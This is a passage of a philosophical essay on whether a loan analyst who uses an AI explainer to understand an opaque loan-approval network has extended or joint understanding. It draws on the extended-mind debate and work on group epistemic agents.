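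The question could also matter in practice. Clark and Chalmers suggest that if minds extend, interfering with someone's surroundings may sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person. Taking Barbara's page away halfway through would then injure her understanding, whereas on the embedded view it would be more like taking away a tool she was using.

Toon says that on the embedded view, Barbara's understanding would be a hybrid, with a cognitive part in her head and a non-cognitive part on the page, and so not strictly a cognitive state. Defenders of the embedded view could avoid this awkward result by saying that her understanding is just the inner part, her ability to use the page.

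### If understanding is an ability

So far, understanding has meant a state of grasping. Toon also considers what follows if understanding is instead an ability, and he divides this account into two versions.

On the behaviourist version, understanding Dutch roll is just doing the right things, such as using the formulas correctly and answering the what-if questions. Barbara does these things, so she understands. Like punctuality, her understanding consists only in what she does, so it makes no sense to ask whether it is inside or outside her head.

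Alternatively, understanding could be whatever state or process underlies the performance. Defenders of the embedded view can then say that the ability is Barbara's and that the paper is part of the setting in which she exercises it, as a road is for a driver. Toon objects that understanding would then no longer be one kind of thing. If Barbara works mainly with diagrams, her understanding will be a kind of visual reasoning, and if she works with formulas, it will be something else. He adds that even if the ability is internal, the process of working out the explanation still takes place partly on the page.

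The loss of unity doesn't seem very serious, and Toon's own theory may have the same problem. He expects the difference between merely believing and understanding to lie in "an assortment of different cognitive acts", including movement, perception and pattern-matching, together with features of the tools. That assortment would differ depending on whether Barbara used a diagram or an equation. Toon also had trouble saying what Barbara understood before she had written anything, but the ability view answers this easily. She had the ability all along, just as a pianist sitting on a bus is still able to play the piano. Of the accounts considered so far, the ability view fits least well with the idea that understanding extends beyond the head.

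Stuart argues in *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding* (2025) that practical understanding in science requires skills, a narrower category than abilities. Skills are specific to a task, can be learned and are partly under a person's control, and the person must also be responsible for having them. Barbara would presumably meet these conditions, since she trained for years to use the page as she does, but someone who had merely acquired a very good tool might not.

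### Is "where?" the wrong question?

No philosopher seems to have published a direct reply to the argument about Barbara. The most interesting challenge to it comes from Toon's own later work. *Minds, materials and metaphors* (Toon 2020) doesn't mention Barbara, but it casts doubt on the question in the earlier paper's title.

Toon's later view is a form of fictionalism, which treats everyday talk about minds as metaphor. Someone who says that Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot is saying something true about the coastline, without claiming that Italy is literally a boot. Toon thinks talk of beliefs works the same way. To say that Inga believes the museum is on 53rd Street is to say that she behaves as if she had a reliable notebook in her head with the address written in it. She has no such notebook, but the pattern in her behaviour is real. Otto, who uses a real notebook, shows much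 the same pattern, so the metaphor fits him too.

The words on the page then matter less than what Otto does with them. Suppose he realises that all the street numbers in his notebook are one too low, but doesn't correct them. He reads "52nd Street", adds one and walks to 53rd. He believes the museum is on 53rd Street, even though that address isn't written in his notebook.

Toon concludes that beliefs are, strictly speaking, nowhere. Asking whether they are inside or outside the head pushes a metaphor too far, like asking which shoulder a man has a chip on. This might explain why intuitions about whether the mind extends beyond the head are so unstable. People readily say that an architect's drawings capture her intentions for a building, including details she could never memorise, but if asked where those intentions are, they are likely to say "in her head".

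Toon's 2023 book *Mind as Metaphor* defends the same position at greater length, according to Srivastava's review, *Rethinking Mental Language* (2025). The position is controversial because most philosophers of mind think that people do have inner representations. An account of belief also may not carry over to understanding. If it does, then Barbara understands Dutch roll because, with a pencil in her hand, she behaves as someone who understands it would, and there is no further fact about how much of her understanding is on the page.

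Fictionalism also makes the boundary fuzzy. Toon has the number of Exeter Library stored in his phone and can't recall it without looking. If he is late for a talk there, the organiser could naturally say, "I wonder why he hasn't called us – he knows the number." When Toon arrives, he could just as naturally apologise that his phone was dead and he didn't know the number.

The loan analyst is in a similar position. Her manager could tell a colleague to ask her about the network because she understands it, and she could later say that she doesn't understand it well enough to answer without the explainer. Both would be speaking naturally, and a fictionalist need not choose between them. But to decide whether to send her alone to meet a regulator, the manager needs to know which questions she can answer with the explainer and which she can answer without it.

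## Can an AI explainer become part of the person who uses it?

Someone who accepts that Barbara's understanding is partly on the paper might still deny that the loan analyst's is partly in the explainer, because Barbara wrote everything on her page herself, while the analyst wrote none of what the explainer gave her.

Toon's argument depends on Barbara grasping the connections *by* writing and drawing, whereas the explainer does much of the connecting for the analyst. It gave her a finished rule, so she didn't have to work out how the two limits fit together. The explainer can also introduce errors, which paper can't. Barbara can find a wrong sign by rechecking the line with the knowledge she used to write it. The analyst can't check an invented detail this way because she lacks the relevant knowledge, which is why she needed an explainer.

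An explainer also adapts to its user. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency. On the mode of existence of Large Language Models*, argue that people can couple with language models more closely than with any earlier technology. They call the result "midtended" agency, and *Generative midtended cognition* (2024) uses the term for a hybrid of human and machine intention. This closeness makes an explainer a better candidate than notes on paper for becoming part of someone's thinking. But an explainer that picks up what the analyst already believes may give her an account that fits her beliefs better than it fits the network.

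The last difference is that the explainer is opaque. Barbara knows all she needs to about how paper works, but nobody can show the analyst how the explainer turns activations into English.

### One opaque network explaining another

Suppose a person can understand something through a tool only if she also understands the tool. The analyst must then understand the explainer before she can understand the loan network. But the explainer is a neural network too, so she needs a second explainer for the first, a third for the second, and so on. The regress would end if she reached a tool simple enough to understand unaided, but she might never find one. She could ask the explainer to explain itself, but that would be circular.

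Otto faces a related problem. A 2018 review of the anthology *Extended Epistemology* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews (NDPR) describes J. Adam Carter and Jesper Kallestrup's proposal that a tool can join a person's cognitive system only if the person has a reliable, non-circular way to endorse the tool's reliability. Otto can't endorse his notebook by consulting it, which would be circular, or by relying on his memory, which is failing.

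The usual reply to the regress is that relying on a tool doesn't require insight into it. *What 'Extended Me' Knows* (Clark, 2015) takes up Fred Adams's example of people with replacement lenses for cataracts, who can see without knowing why the lenses are reliable. Inga doesn't know how her brain stores the museum's address either. The reply also seems to work for understanding. The analyst claims to understand the loan network, not how the explainer works. Her own brain is at least as opaque to her as the explainer. If that doesn't stop her from understanding the network, the explainer's opacity alone can't either.

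Reliance without insight requires the tool to be reliable, which is hard to establish for a neural network. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) imagine a network that detects stop signs in photographs. Its training shows only that it responds to *some* property that most of the stop-sign photographs had and most of the others lacked. The property may be too complicated for anyone to grasp, and new photographs of stop signs may not have it. A few pieces of coloured tape on a sign can make such a network fail, even though a person would still recognise the sign easily. An explainer that learned from questions with known answers could fail in the same way when it is used on a loan model unlike anything in its training.

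So the analyst faces an ordinary problem of evidence rather than a regress, and she is better placed than Otto to solve it. She can enter a made-up application into the loan network and see whether the network rejects it as the explainer predicted. This test isn't circular, because it requires no insight into the explainer. But it only checks claims about what the network will output. She has no equally simple way to check the explainer's report that the network has "registered" a recent house move.

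### The glue-and-trust conditions in the analyst's office

Clark and Chalmers require a tool to be reliably available, easily accessible and automatically endorsed. One afternoon with the explainer isn't enough to meet the first condition. If the analyst had consulted it every working day for a year, whenever she had a question about the network, she would be much closer to Otto. The overnight outage needn't matter, since Otto keeps his beliefs even when he is in the shower and can't reach his notebook. A more serious difference is that the supplier can replace the explainer with a version that answers the same question differently, while Otto's entries stay as he wrote them.

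The explainer is easy to access, because the analyst can ask it questions in plain English. But she had to think of asking about house moves, whereas Otto knows what he is looking for. The teaching explainers that Kim and colleagues propose would help, because they would mention house moves without being asked.

Otto also consciously accepted each entry when he wrote it, though Clark and Chalmers hesitated to require this. The analyst can't have already accepted answers that the explainer composes only when she asks. If past acceptance isn't required, the problem of directory assistance returns on a larger scale. The explainer could answer millions of questions about the loan network, and it would be odd to say that the analyst already has beliefs about all those applicants.

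Clark and Chalmers don't apply their conditions rigidly. Cappelen and Dever stress that Clark and Chalmers offer the conditions as generalisations from examples, without a theoretical justification, and allow that the answer may depend on context. Clark and Chalmers also suggest that a waiter could hold some of a regular customer's beliefs about her favourite meals. So the analyst's mixed record on availability and past acceptance may not rule the explainer out. Automatic endorsement is a bigger problem, because meeting that condition would make the analyst worse at her job.

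### A careful user checks

Otto trusts his notebook without checking it, but people should fact-check a language model's answers. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, cite a 2024 study in which models mostly gave their confidence as 80 to 100 per cent, however accurate they were. They conclude that a language model used well fails the classical conditions and is "consulted, not extended". An analyst who uses the explainer well doesn't automatically believe it, so it isn't part of her mind.

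According to the NDPR review, Isaac Record and Boaz Miller argue that philosophers should reject the condition of automatic trust and reconsider the extended mind thesis. They examined how drivers use their phones to navigate and found that the phone does not meet this condition. They also argue that users of technology often have a duty to check it, especially when the stakes are high.

Margondai and colleagues prefer a different category, the "AI extender", which José Hernández-Orallo and Karina Vold introduced in 2019. On their summary, an AI system can be an extender even if the user does not automatically endorse its output. Extenders differ from notebooks and calculators because they are adaptive and capable, which brings its own risks. The user's own ability may weaken, she may become dependent on the system, and someone may manipulate her through it. For example, the analyst could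 lose the habit of looking through old decisions herself, or the supplier could adjust the explainer to play down faults in the supplier's own models.

The category fits her explainer well, but it doesn't settle who understands the loan network. A defender of the embedded view could accept it fully and add that an extender is a very powerful tool. Margondai and colleagues think it is more important to ask what the coupled system can achieve and how the coupling affects the person when unaided.

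Automatic endorsement may also be less blind than this conflict suggests. Otto doesn't check each notebook entry before acting on it, but he would presumably stop trusting the notebook if it repeatedly led him to the wrong street. Perhaps the analyst could rely on the explainer in the same way. Clark tries to work out how this kind of reliance is possible.

### Clark's dilemma

Many philosophers hold that a true belief is knowledge only if the person has it because of her own cognitive ability. In *Extended virtue epistemology*, Pritchard (2018) thinks that a tool can supply knowledge if the person has integrated it into her cognitive character, which is roughly the set of abilities and habits with which she forms beliefs. Once the tool is integrated, its outputs feed into her memory and further inquiries, which affect how she uses it next, and she adjusts something when it conflicts with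 another source. She needn't be able to give reasons for trusting the tool.

Clark starts from an earlier paper by Pritchard (2010). In one of its examples, a man called Temp reads a room's temperature from a thermometer. The thermometer is faulty, but a hidden helper keeps adjusting the room's temperature to match the reading. Temp's beliefs are true every time, yet he doesn't know the temperature, because his success doesn't come from any ability of his.

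Pritchard considered two versions of the requirement. On the strong version, a person knows something if and only if her true belief comes from a reliable, integrated process and her success is *primarily* to the credit of her own cognitive agency. The weak version, which he favoured, is only a necessary condition and requires that her success be to her credit *to a significant degree*. It allows that Jenny knows the way when she gets off a train in a strange town and gets directions from the first person she meets. Jenny depends heavily on her informant, but she wouldn't have asked an obvious tourist or believed an absurd answer.

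Pritchard argued that Otto meets the weak version because he realised that his memory was failing and deliberately took up the notebook to compensate. Clark replies that he and Chalmers purposely left any such decision out of the story. People don't usually treat their own memory as an object to inspect and manage, so the more Otto manages his notebook, the less it resembles a memory. Clark calls the result the Extended Knowledge Dilemma:

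- If Otto consciously treats the notebook as something to check, it may give him knowledge, but it looks like outside equipment.
- If he uses it without any such thought, it may be part of him, but it doesn't seem to give him knowledge, because his success doesn't reflect his own ability.

Clark compares a skilled darts player with someone whose "intelligent" dart finds the bull's-eye by itself. The analyst can use the explainer as an instrument by checking it, or she can simply pass on what it produces, like the person throwing the intelligent dart.

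Clark's solution relies on predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly predicts what the senses will deliver and corrects itself when it is wrong. On this theory, the brain also keeps estimating how reliable each source of information is in the circumstances, which is called precision weighting. On a foggy day, for example, it gives less weight to vision. All this can happen without the person being aware of it.

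Suppose Temp's helper takes Wednesdays off. Temp could notice that things go wrong on Wednesdays and decide to ignore the thermometer then. Clark's variant, Temp2, never notices. Her brain comes to associate signs of Wednesday, such as the word on her computer screen, with bad readings, and on those days she looks at the thermometer without taking in what it shows. If the helper switched to Tuesdays, her brain would slowly adjust. Clark argues that Temp2 is taking good care of her beliefs, even though she never thinks about the thermometer. Otto's brain can assess the notebook in the same way, so the notebook can both be part of his mind and give him knowledge.

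After some months, the analyst might similarly start skimming over the often invented details in the explainer's answers without having decided to distrust them. But Temp2's brain needs evidence that the Wednesday readings are wrong, and if nobody exposes the explainer's mistakes, the analyst's brain has nothing to learn from. So Clark's solution probably works much better for thermometers and notebooks, whose errors soon cause trouble, than for explanations of a network that nobody else understands.

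Clark thinks conscious checking is useful. A person whose calculator shows a number far from her rough estimate can ask whether she mistyped something or the device is faulty. People also use conscious scrutiny to teach one another to test their sources. But he calls such scrutiny "icing on the cake" as far as having a mind is concerned.

### Is care below awareness enough?

In *Is a subpersonal epistemology possible?*, Naeem (2020) argues against leaving integration entirely to processes below awareness. Naeem thinks the dilemma arises only for someone who wants one set of conditions to explain both how a tool becomes part of a person's cognition and how it becomes a source of knowledge for her. These are different achievements, since a tool can extend someone's cognition immediately, but integrating it well enough to gain knowledge from it almost always takes time.

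Naeem also objects that precision weighting is too widespread to explain responsible belief. Clark says it operates at every level of the brain, including levels that process information about wavelengths of light and have nothing to do with beliefs. And a mechanism in the brain may be sensitive to a tool's failures without making the *person* sensitive to them. Naeem argues that to use a tool responsibly, a person must be able to respond to defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a belief or its source.

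A further objection concerns someone who has an AI assistant like Amazon's Alexa in her home, phone, watch and car. If the right exchange of information between her brain and the assistant were enough for knowledge, the amount she "knew" would grow out of control. Naeem calls this knowledge bloat and concludes that any account of integration must link these hidden processes to the whole person, even if only weakly and indirectly.

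Clark could accept a good deal of bloat because his theory already credits people with more knowledge than common sense does. Bloat is harder to accept for understanding. Hidden processes might lead the analyst to trust the right sentences, but she would still have to connect them to understand.

Pritchard likewise concludes that abilities can extend beyond the person, but that intellectual virtues, such as conscientiousness and open-mindedness, can't. He imagines a device that prompts its owner to reconsider whenever she jumps to a conclusion. She may come to use it so smoothly that it becomes part of an extended ability. But if she uses it because she cares about the truth and has worked out why it helps, the device is once again an instrument, and most of the credit for her success is her own. Pritchard also worries about a child who has instant access to countless facts and never questions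 any of them. He thinks her education has failed, even if she knows those facts.

According to the NDPR review, Pritchard adds in his *Extended Epistemology* chapter that understanding requires a person to be active and to reflect critically. Combined with his claim about instruments, this suggests that an analyst who gains understanding from the explainer does so as its user. On Pritchard's view, then, extended *knowledge* of the loan network would be possible, but extended *understanding* would be much harder to achieve.

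### Taking over the explainer's errors

If a tool becomes part of a person's cognition, its mistakes become that person's mistakes. Neural networks make strange mistakes, such as failing to recognise an obvious car. Michael Wheeler argued in 2019 that people who stop noticing such a system are badly placed to catch its errors, so designers should make sure users keep noticing it. Naeem and Hauser consider this too strict in *Should We Discourage AI Extension?* (2024).

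They imagine EarSpeak, an earpiece that names the objects in front of a blind person. After a year, Saira no longer notices the voice and is simply aware that there is a door ahead. Amna has an early model that doesn't announce doors. She keeps bumping into them, so she has to pay constant attention, and the device can't fade from her awareness. If she keeps it, she may learn to trust what it announces without assuming that nothing is there when it announces nothing, until this takes no effort. She could then use the device reliably despite its flaws. If Saira's device later developed a fault and missed the table in her own kitchen, the conflict with what she already knows would make her notice the device again.

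Naeem and Hauser conclude that extending cognition into a tool is dangerous when the person can't notice the tool's failures. She could learn to notice them by learning why the tool works and when it doesn't, but the opacity of neural networks often makes this impossible. The alternative is to use the tool for a long time and in varied ways, until the beliefs she gets from it are so entangled with her other beliefs that she would notice a malfunction.

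Checking an AI's output against what one already knows works best for experts. If a surgical AI suggests cutting an important vein in the heart, a cardiologist's training will make her suspect an error. A layperson who asks a chatbot how deep-sea creatures get their energy can reject "directly from the sun" because she knows the deep sea is dark, but she lacks the knowledge to reject the false claim that they eat certain rocks.

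The loan analyst's position is worse than the layperson's, because there are experts on deep-sea creatures but none on her network. Her knowledge of lending may also mislead her. If the explainer reports that the network rejects people with very low debts, she will suspect a mistake, but the report may be right, because networks do learn strange rules. If the explainer reports that the network penalises high debts, she will probably believe it, even if the explainer has guessed. Her best defence is still to test applications on the network itself, but to do that she has to stop and check.

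Naeem and Hauser recommend that AI systems report confidence levels and fail in obvious ways. Current explainers, including activation oracles, often do neither. Naeem and Hauser also accept that a system prone to many subtle errors should keep drawing attention to itself. Explainers that mix accurate themes with invented details seem to be systems of this kind, so Wheeler's advice looks right for them, at least for now.

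### Does a tool have to go unnoticed?

Wheeler's advice assumes that paying attention to a tool stops it from becoming part of the user's mind. This assumption comes from a comparison with manual skill, where an experienced carpenter thinks about the nail and not the hammer. Philosophers call this *phenomenal transparency*. It is unrelated to whether anyone can see how the tool works, so an explainer could have it even if its inner workings were completely opaque.

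Smart, Andrada and Clowes (2022), in *Phenomenal transparency and the extended mind*, argue that going unnoticed is neither necessary nor sufficient for a tool to be part of someone's cognition. We can ask of any mechanism, including an astrophysical one, whether something is a component of it or only influences it from outside. Awareness is irrelevant to answering that question for a star, so it's hard to see why it should decide the answer for a mind.

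A defender of Wheeler could reply that minds are a special case, because the question is which mechanism belongs to a particular person, and her experience might bear on that. But Barbara's case also counts against Wheeler. She stares at her page, checks it and crosses things out, so if Toon is right that the page is part of her thinking, it is part of her thinking even while she is paying attention to it.

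If a tool doesn't have to go unnoticed to be part of its user, the analyst can inspect the explainer's answers without turning it into an outside tool, and one side of Clark's dilemma is much weaker. Smart and colleagues note that Clark once described experience as no more than a "clue" to whether a mind is extended. Dropping the requirement removes one objection to counting the explainer as part of her, but it gives no positive reason to do so. In Barbara's case, the reason was that she did the connecting on the page. The analyst's case would be similar if she used the explainer's answers to build and test her own account of the network, but much weaker if she only read them.

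### Borrowed concepts

An explainer might also extend what the analyst can think about. Her "25 per cent if they have moved house" may approximate something with no name in English, such as a particular mixture of address changes, job changes and form-filling habits. Cappelen and Dever argue that AI systems can have concepts of their own, and suggest that if such a system is part of a person's mind, she acquires its conceptual abilities. On this view, if the explainer were part of the analyst's mind and had a concept that matched the mixture exactly, she would have that concept too.

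They offer this as a conjecture and compare it with the way people depend on experts for the meanings of words. In Tyler Burge's example, a patient believes he has arthritis in his thigh. He is wrong, because arthritis is a disease of the joints, but his belief is still about arthritis because the medical community settles what the word means.

The comparison makes borrowed concepts seem more believable but less useful. Burge's patient can think about arthritis while understanding it badly. Likewise, the analyst might be able to think about the nameless mixture, but she wouldn't be able to say which applicants have it or what would happen if they changed jobs. Cappelen and Dever admit that counting AI systems as parts of ourselves leaves the questions about their content roughly as hard as before. They become questions about parts of our own minds that are hard to understand, and an analyst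 whose mind included the explainer would gain one such part.

### Which of them is extended?

Many language models retrieve information from external stores, much as Otto does. Margondai and colleagues cite Clark's recent work for the claim that such models are converging with the idea of the extended mind. But Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025), in *ChatGPT, extended*, mainly ask whether the store extends the model, not whether the model extends its user.

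They built Digital Andy, a GPT-3.5 model with access to a database of 58 of Clark's publications. When someone asks a question, an app searches the database and adds relevant passages to the prompt. They don't think it matters much that the model often gave reasonable answers without the database, because a person who can multiply in her head may still extend her thinking when she uses paper. They are more troubled that the app starts the search, whereas Otto decides to open his notebook. On balance they deny that Digital Andy is an extended system, though they disagree among themselves about how important this problem is. They are more hopeful about newer models that control when a search is run.

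The analyst passes this test when she asks the explainer a question. But some explainers, like the research agent that Haklay and colleagues studied, now choose their own experiments. The analyst starts the process and receives the result, but the explainer directs most of the steps in between. Smart and colleagues ask why the app should count as part of Digital Andy's extended processing, when Digital Andy could equally be part of the app's. If the explainer stops to ask the analyst what a field on the form means, we could just as well describe her as a resource for the explainer.

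Keith Harris defends a version of the extended mind thesis but argues that extending a mind doesn't extend the self. On his view, the extended mental states don't belong to the person who linked up with the tool. If he is right, the explainer could be part of a mind that understands the loan network even if the analyst doesn't understand it.

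## Can the human and the AI together be the one that understands?

If Harris is right and the analyst isn't the one who understands the loan network, the analyst and the AI together might be. The joint system would then be an epistemic subject in its own right.

Saying that the analyst and the AI understand a model jointly is different from saying that the analyst has extended understanding. In extended understanding, the analyst is the one who understands, just as a man who moves a piano with a trolley has moved it himself, with help. Joint understanding belongs to the analyst and the AI together, as when two friends carry a piano downstairs and neither carries it alone.

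Philosophers of science draw a similar distinction. In *Active Externalism, Virtue Reliabilism and Scientific Knowledge*, Palermos uses extended cognition to explain what scientists know through instruments and theories, and distributed cognition to explain the collective knowledge of "epistemic group agents". In *Pritchard’s reply to commentaries on ‘Socially Extended Scientific Knowledge’*, Pritchard reserves "distributed knowledge" for group knowledge that can't be reduced to what the members know. He adds that a fault in how a team works together, such as giving some members more credibility than they deserve, doesn't show that the team has this kind of knowledge.

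Scientific software counts as an instrument under Palermos's division, so the analyst and her explainer would together be one extended person. But an explainer converses and sometimes chooses its own experiments, so it is less obviously an instrument than a microscope.

### Three claims about one afternoon

Chen and colleagues distinguish four levels at which the S in "S understands T" can be specified. The simplest are a *base system* (a whole class of models) and a *trained system* (one particular model). An *embedded system* is a trained system with access to something it can consult while working, such as the internet or a person's instructions. A *distributed system* is the whole ensemble of models and resources, and its understanding need not reside in any one part. The levels apply to people too. A graduate who understands first-order logic when they have pencil and paper is an embedded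 system, and the scientific community is a distributed one.

("Embedded" is an unlucky word here, because it has nothing to do with the embedded view. Barbara with her page is an embedded system whether or not the page is part of her mind.)

In their main example, a person guides GPT-4 through logic problems step by step. We can ask whether GPT-4 understands the problems with this help, or whether GPT-4 and the person understand them as a unit. Here the *person* is the resource. That gives at least three claims about the analyst's afternoon:

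- The analyst, with access to the explainer, understands when the network rejects applicants.
- The explainer, with access to the analyst, understands it.
- The analyst and the explainer understand it as a unit.

All three fit the same record of correct answers. Chen and colleagues offer the levels as a vocabulary for making claims precise, so they don't say which claim is right. They also point out that the levels can blur, because a product that looks like one model may send different questions to different models. The explainer might be such a product, in which case the analyst would already be working with a distributed system and couldn't tell.

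### Treating the pair as a thinker

*A conceptual defense for when groups should be regarded as epistemic agents with understanding* (Delarivière, 2020) treats understanding as a set of abilities. This makes group understanding easier to accept, since groups can do things that their members can't. But an ability isn't enough to make something a subject that understands. For example, a lock and a key can do together what neither can do alone, but they don't think.

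Delarivière counts something as a subject if the *epistemic stance* works on it, meaning that we can predict its behaviour by treating it as having beliefs and epistemic aims. This resembles the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance. Someone playing against a chess computer can predict its moves much better by asking what it would do if it wanted to win than by tracing the electricity through its circuits.

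Suppose the analyst and the explainer answer questions from a shared address called Loan Desk, and the manager doesn't know who or what writes the replies. She assumes the Desk believes there is a 25 per cent limit, so she expects it to predict a rejection for someone who has debts at 30 per cent and moved last month. She also assumes it wants to be right about the network, so she expects it to investigate if she forwards a surprising acceptance. If her expectations keep coming true, the stance of treating the Desk as having beliefs and desires is working.

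Delarivière attributes the stance's success to two features of the group. The first is *macro-systematicity*, a higher-level pattern that a theory can exploit regardless of what produces it, which gives the stance its explanatory power. The second is *emergence*, the lack of a straightforward mapping between what the members do and what the group does, which makes that power available only at the level of the group.

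The phrase "regardless of what produces it" supports the claim that the loan pair understands the model. The explainer's opacity caused much of the difficulty in treating it as part of the analyst, but someone who takes the epistemic stance ignores the inner workings of everything, including the analyst's brain.

Emergence is the harder requirement. Without it, a group faces the reducibility problem, which is that describing the group adds nothing to describing its members. For example, "The village knows the way to the station" usually means only that the villagers know it. Some groups avoid this problem. Patton (2019), who also believes in group subjects, cites Deborah Tollefsen's analysis of legal decisions. In a standard example, three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable. The defendant is liable only if the contract was valid and the defendant did what it forbids.

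| | Valid contract? | Did what it forbids? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the court votes on the first two questions and draws its conclusion from those votes, it will hold the defendant liable, although two of the three judges think otherwise. A lawyer trying to predict the court's next ruling should look at what the court has committed itself to rather than count the judges' opinions on liability, which would mislead her. Still, anyone who knew all the votes and the procedure could calculate the verdict. This type of emergence comes in degrees, and Delarivière describes a gradual shift from reducibility to emergence.

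Even a stance that works might not describe a real subject. *Do Scientific Communities Understand?* gives a fictionalist account of whole disciplines, in which scientists can keep talking about a community's understanding without treating the community as a collective subject. The manager could likewise talk about what the Desk believes while thinking there is only an analyst and a program. This is easy to accept when the talk is just shorthand, but harder if her predictions about the Desk succeed and she couldn't make them by describing the analyst and the program separately.

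### Does the pair add anything to its members?

If the analyst only forwards each question to the explainer and copies out the reply, the manager could replace "the Desk" with "the explainer" in all her predictions and they would be just as accurate. If the analyst instead knows both limits by heart and keeps the explainer open out of habit, the Desk's answers are the analyst's alone.

Dividing the work by subject doesn't help much. The analyst might answer questions about what the fields on the form mean, while the explainer answers questions about what the network does with them. The Desk would know more than either member, but its knowledge would just be the sum of theirs.

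A better candidate is a case where the two members combine their contributions to reach a conclusion neither could have reached alone. The explainer finds that the network treats a blank moving date as if the applicant had moved recently. The analyst knows that clerks at some branches leave the box blank for people who have lived at one address all their lives, which nobody could discover by inspecting the network. Together, these facts imply that the network holds some of the most settled applicants to the stricter limit.

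But somebody still has to put the two facts together. If the analyst reads the explainer's finding and sees what it implies, she is the one who understands, and the explainer was an informative tool. If she types in the remark about the clerks and the explainer draws the conclusion, any understanding is the explainer's. For the pair to be what understands, the connection would have to be spread across both members, with neither grasping all of it.

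Perhaps a long collaboration could produce joint understanding. Over a year, the two might correct each other hundreds of times, with the analyst remembering some of the corrections and the explainer's stored notes holding the others. A hard question would then take several exchanges to answer, and neither member could reconstruct the reasoning alone. In that case, the manager would do better to think about the Desk as a whole than about either member. Large research teams are often in roughly this position. It is much harder for a pair to reach, because only two members can hold the knowledge, and one of them usually ends up with all of it.

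The analyst's original afternoon fails the test. The explainer gave her a finished rule, and the pair's answers followed from it.

Patton uses a broader notion of emergence, from the philosopher William Wimsatt, in which a property is emergent if it depends on how the parts are organised. The mass of a pile of electronic components is the sum of their masses however they are arranged, but the components make a radio only when arranged in the right way. By this standard the loan pair is emergent, since the analyst and the explainer can't swap jobs. But a nurse with a thermometer is emergent too, because it takes both to report a fever. Wimsatt's notion distinguishes organised systems from heaps, but it doesn't distinguish a joint subject from a person using a tool.

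### Look-up tables, rule books and archives

An account based on abilities has to deal with systems that seem to have the abilities by crude means. Chen and colleagues mention Ned Block's suggestion that a machine using look-up tables could mimic intelligence without understanding anything. Suppose the explainer were a giant table, with a row for every possible application and the network's decision on it.

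Nobody could build the table. Thirty fields with only ten possible entries each would give $10^{30}$ rows, and a machine that filled in a billion rows a second would need about 32 trillion years. So a real explainer that does well on arbitrary new forms must be using regularities in how the network decides. That answers the practical worry, but the epistemic stance still has a problem in principle. It applies however the behaviour is produced, so it would work just as well on the table.

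A simpler version of the objection replaces the impossible table with the loan network itself, which always gives its own verdicts correctly. The analyst can enter any form, change the moving date and enter it again. Understanding must therefore take more than predicting verdicts, or the analyst and the network would have jointly understood the network before the explainer was introduced. It must include other abilities, such as saying which of an applicant's details made the difference, stating a rule short enough to use, and anticipating what would change if the lender retrained the network. An explainer can contribute to these abilities in ways that raw access to the network mostly doesn't.

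The same problem arises if the analyst follows rules blindly. The usual objection to Searle's Chinese Room is that the person is only one component, and that the whole room, including the book, understands Chinese. This "systems reply" has the same form as the claim that the analyst and the AI together understand the loan network. Searle answered that if the person memorised the book and did all the work in his head, there would be no larger system left, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Critics respond that the memorised program might support a second mind in the same brain, so the thought experiment doesn't settle whether the whole system understands.

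It is more useful to ask, as Toon did about working by rote, what happens when circumstances change. If the lender retrains the network, a pair that follows rules blindly will keep giving the old answers. If the pair instead notices the errors, finds out which limit has moved and revises its account, blind rule-following can't explain its success. But the reducibility problem returns here, because the explainer may have done all the noticing and revising.

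It is also unclear where the joint system ends. The pair uses the archive of old decisions, the server that holds the notes, and the loan network itself whenever the analyst tests a form. Chen and colleagues' definition doesn't exclude any of these, because a distributed system can contain resources as well as models. Including the archive seems harmless, but including the network would make it part of the system that is supposed to understand it.

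### Agents and tools

Patton draws the boundary more strictly. He thinks a scientific community can delegate authority to experts but not to a telescope or a database. The question had come up in his field, scientonomy, which studies how scientific communities change their theories and methods.

Patton defines an epistemic agent as one that can take stances towards theories, questions and methods, for example by accepting a theory. (By "stance", Patton means an attitude that the agent takes to a theory, whereas Delarivière means an attitude that an observer takes to the agent.) The agent must understand what the theory means and what the alternatives are, and be able to use reason to choose among them for the purpose of gaining knowledge.

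An epistemic tool is a physical object or system that takes no such stances. Something is a tool for an agent if there is a procedure by which it can provide a source of knowledge that the agent's own method accepts for answering some question. Patton's examples include a thermometer, a text and a particle accelerator. He argues that relying on a tool differs from delegating authority to another agent.

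The analyst asks the explainer about house moves, tests its answer on ten made-up forms and accepts the 25 per cent limit. She has taken a stance for a reason. If the explainer is a tool, it has only supplied material for her to take a stance on. Patton argues that a community can be an epistemic agent because it contains individual agents who understand the theories in question and coordinate their work towards a shared aim. The analyst and a tool cannot form such a community, because the analyst would be the only agent in it.

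The explainer is harder to classify as a tool than a thermometer is. The research agent that Haklay and colleagues studied chooses among hypotheses by running experiments, which looks a lot like accepting a theory for a reason. Patton's definition doesn't exclude machines as such. He draws on naturalistic accounts of agency, including some that treat having intentions as a way of interpreting a physical system, and he cites Dennett for the idea that even a thermostat has a derived form of agency. Whether the explainer is a tool therefore depends mainly on whether it understands the sentences it produces, which is disputed.

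Settling that dispute in the explainer's favour might not do much to support the case for joint understanding. If the explainer understands its own sentences about the loan network and has good reasons for them, it may well understand the network by itself. There would then be less need to treat the person and the explainer together as a third agent.

### Who answers for the pair?

Other people will have to depend on whatever the pair reports. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, argues that AI upsets the way scientists usually manage such dependence. Research teams divide their work so finely that members often lack the expertise to check one another. Koskinen accepts the common view that members therefore have to trust one another, which involves more than reliance. A colleague who fakes data betrays the team, whereas a rope that breaks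 does not betray the climber who relied on it. This kind of trust is appropriate only toward someone who can take responsibility for their actions.

Scientists document their work so that others can check it, and they submit it to peer review. Even honest researchers are not fully aware of their own background assumptions, and these practices guard against that too. This weakens the comparison between an opaque explainer and an opaque brain, because people have had a long time to develop ways of catching the mistakes brains make.

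According to Koskinen's reconstruction of the accepted view, a scientist may rely on an instrument that is opaque to her as long as someone trustworthy understands how it works and takes responsibility for it. Many AI applications are opaque to everyone, so no such person exists for them.

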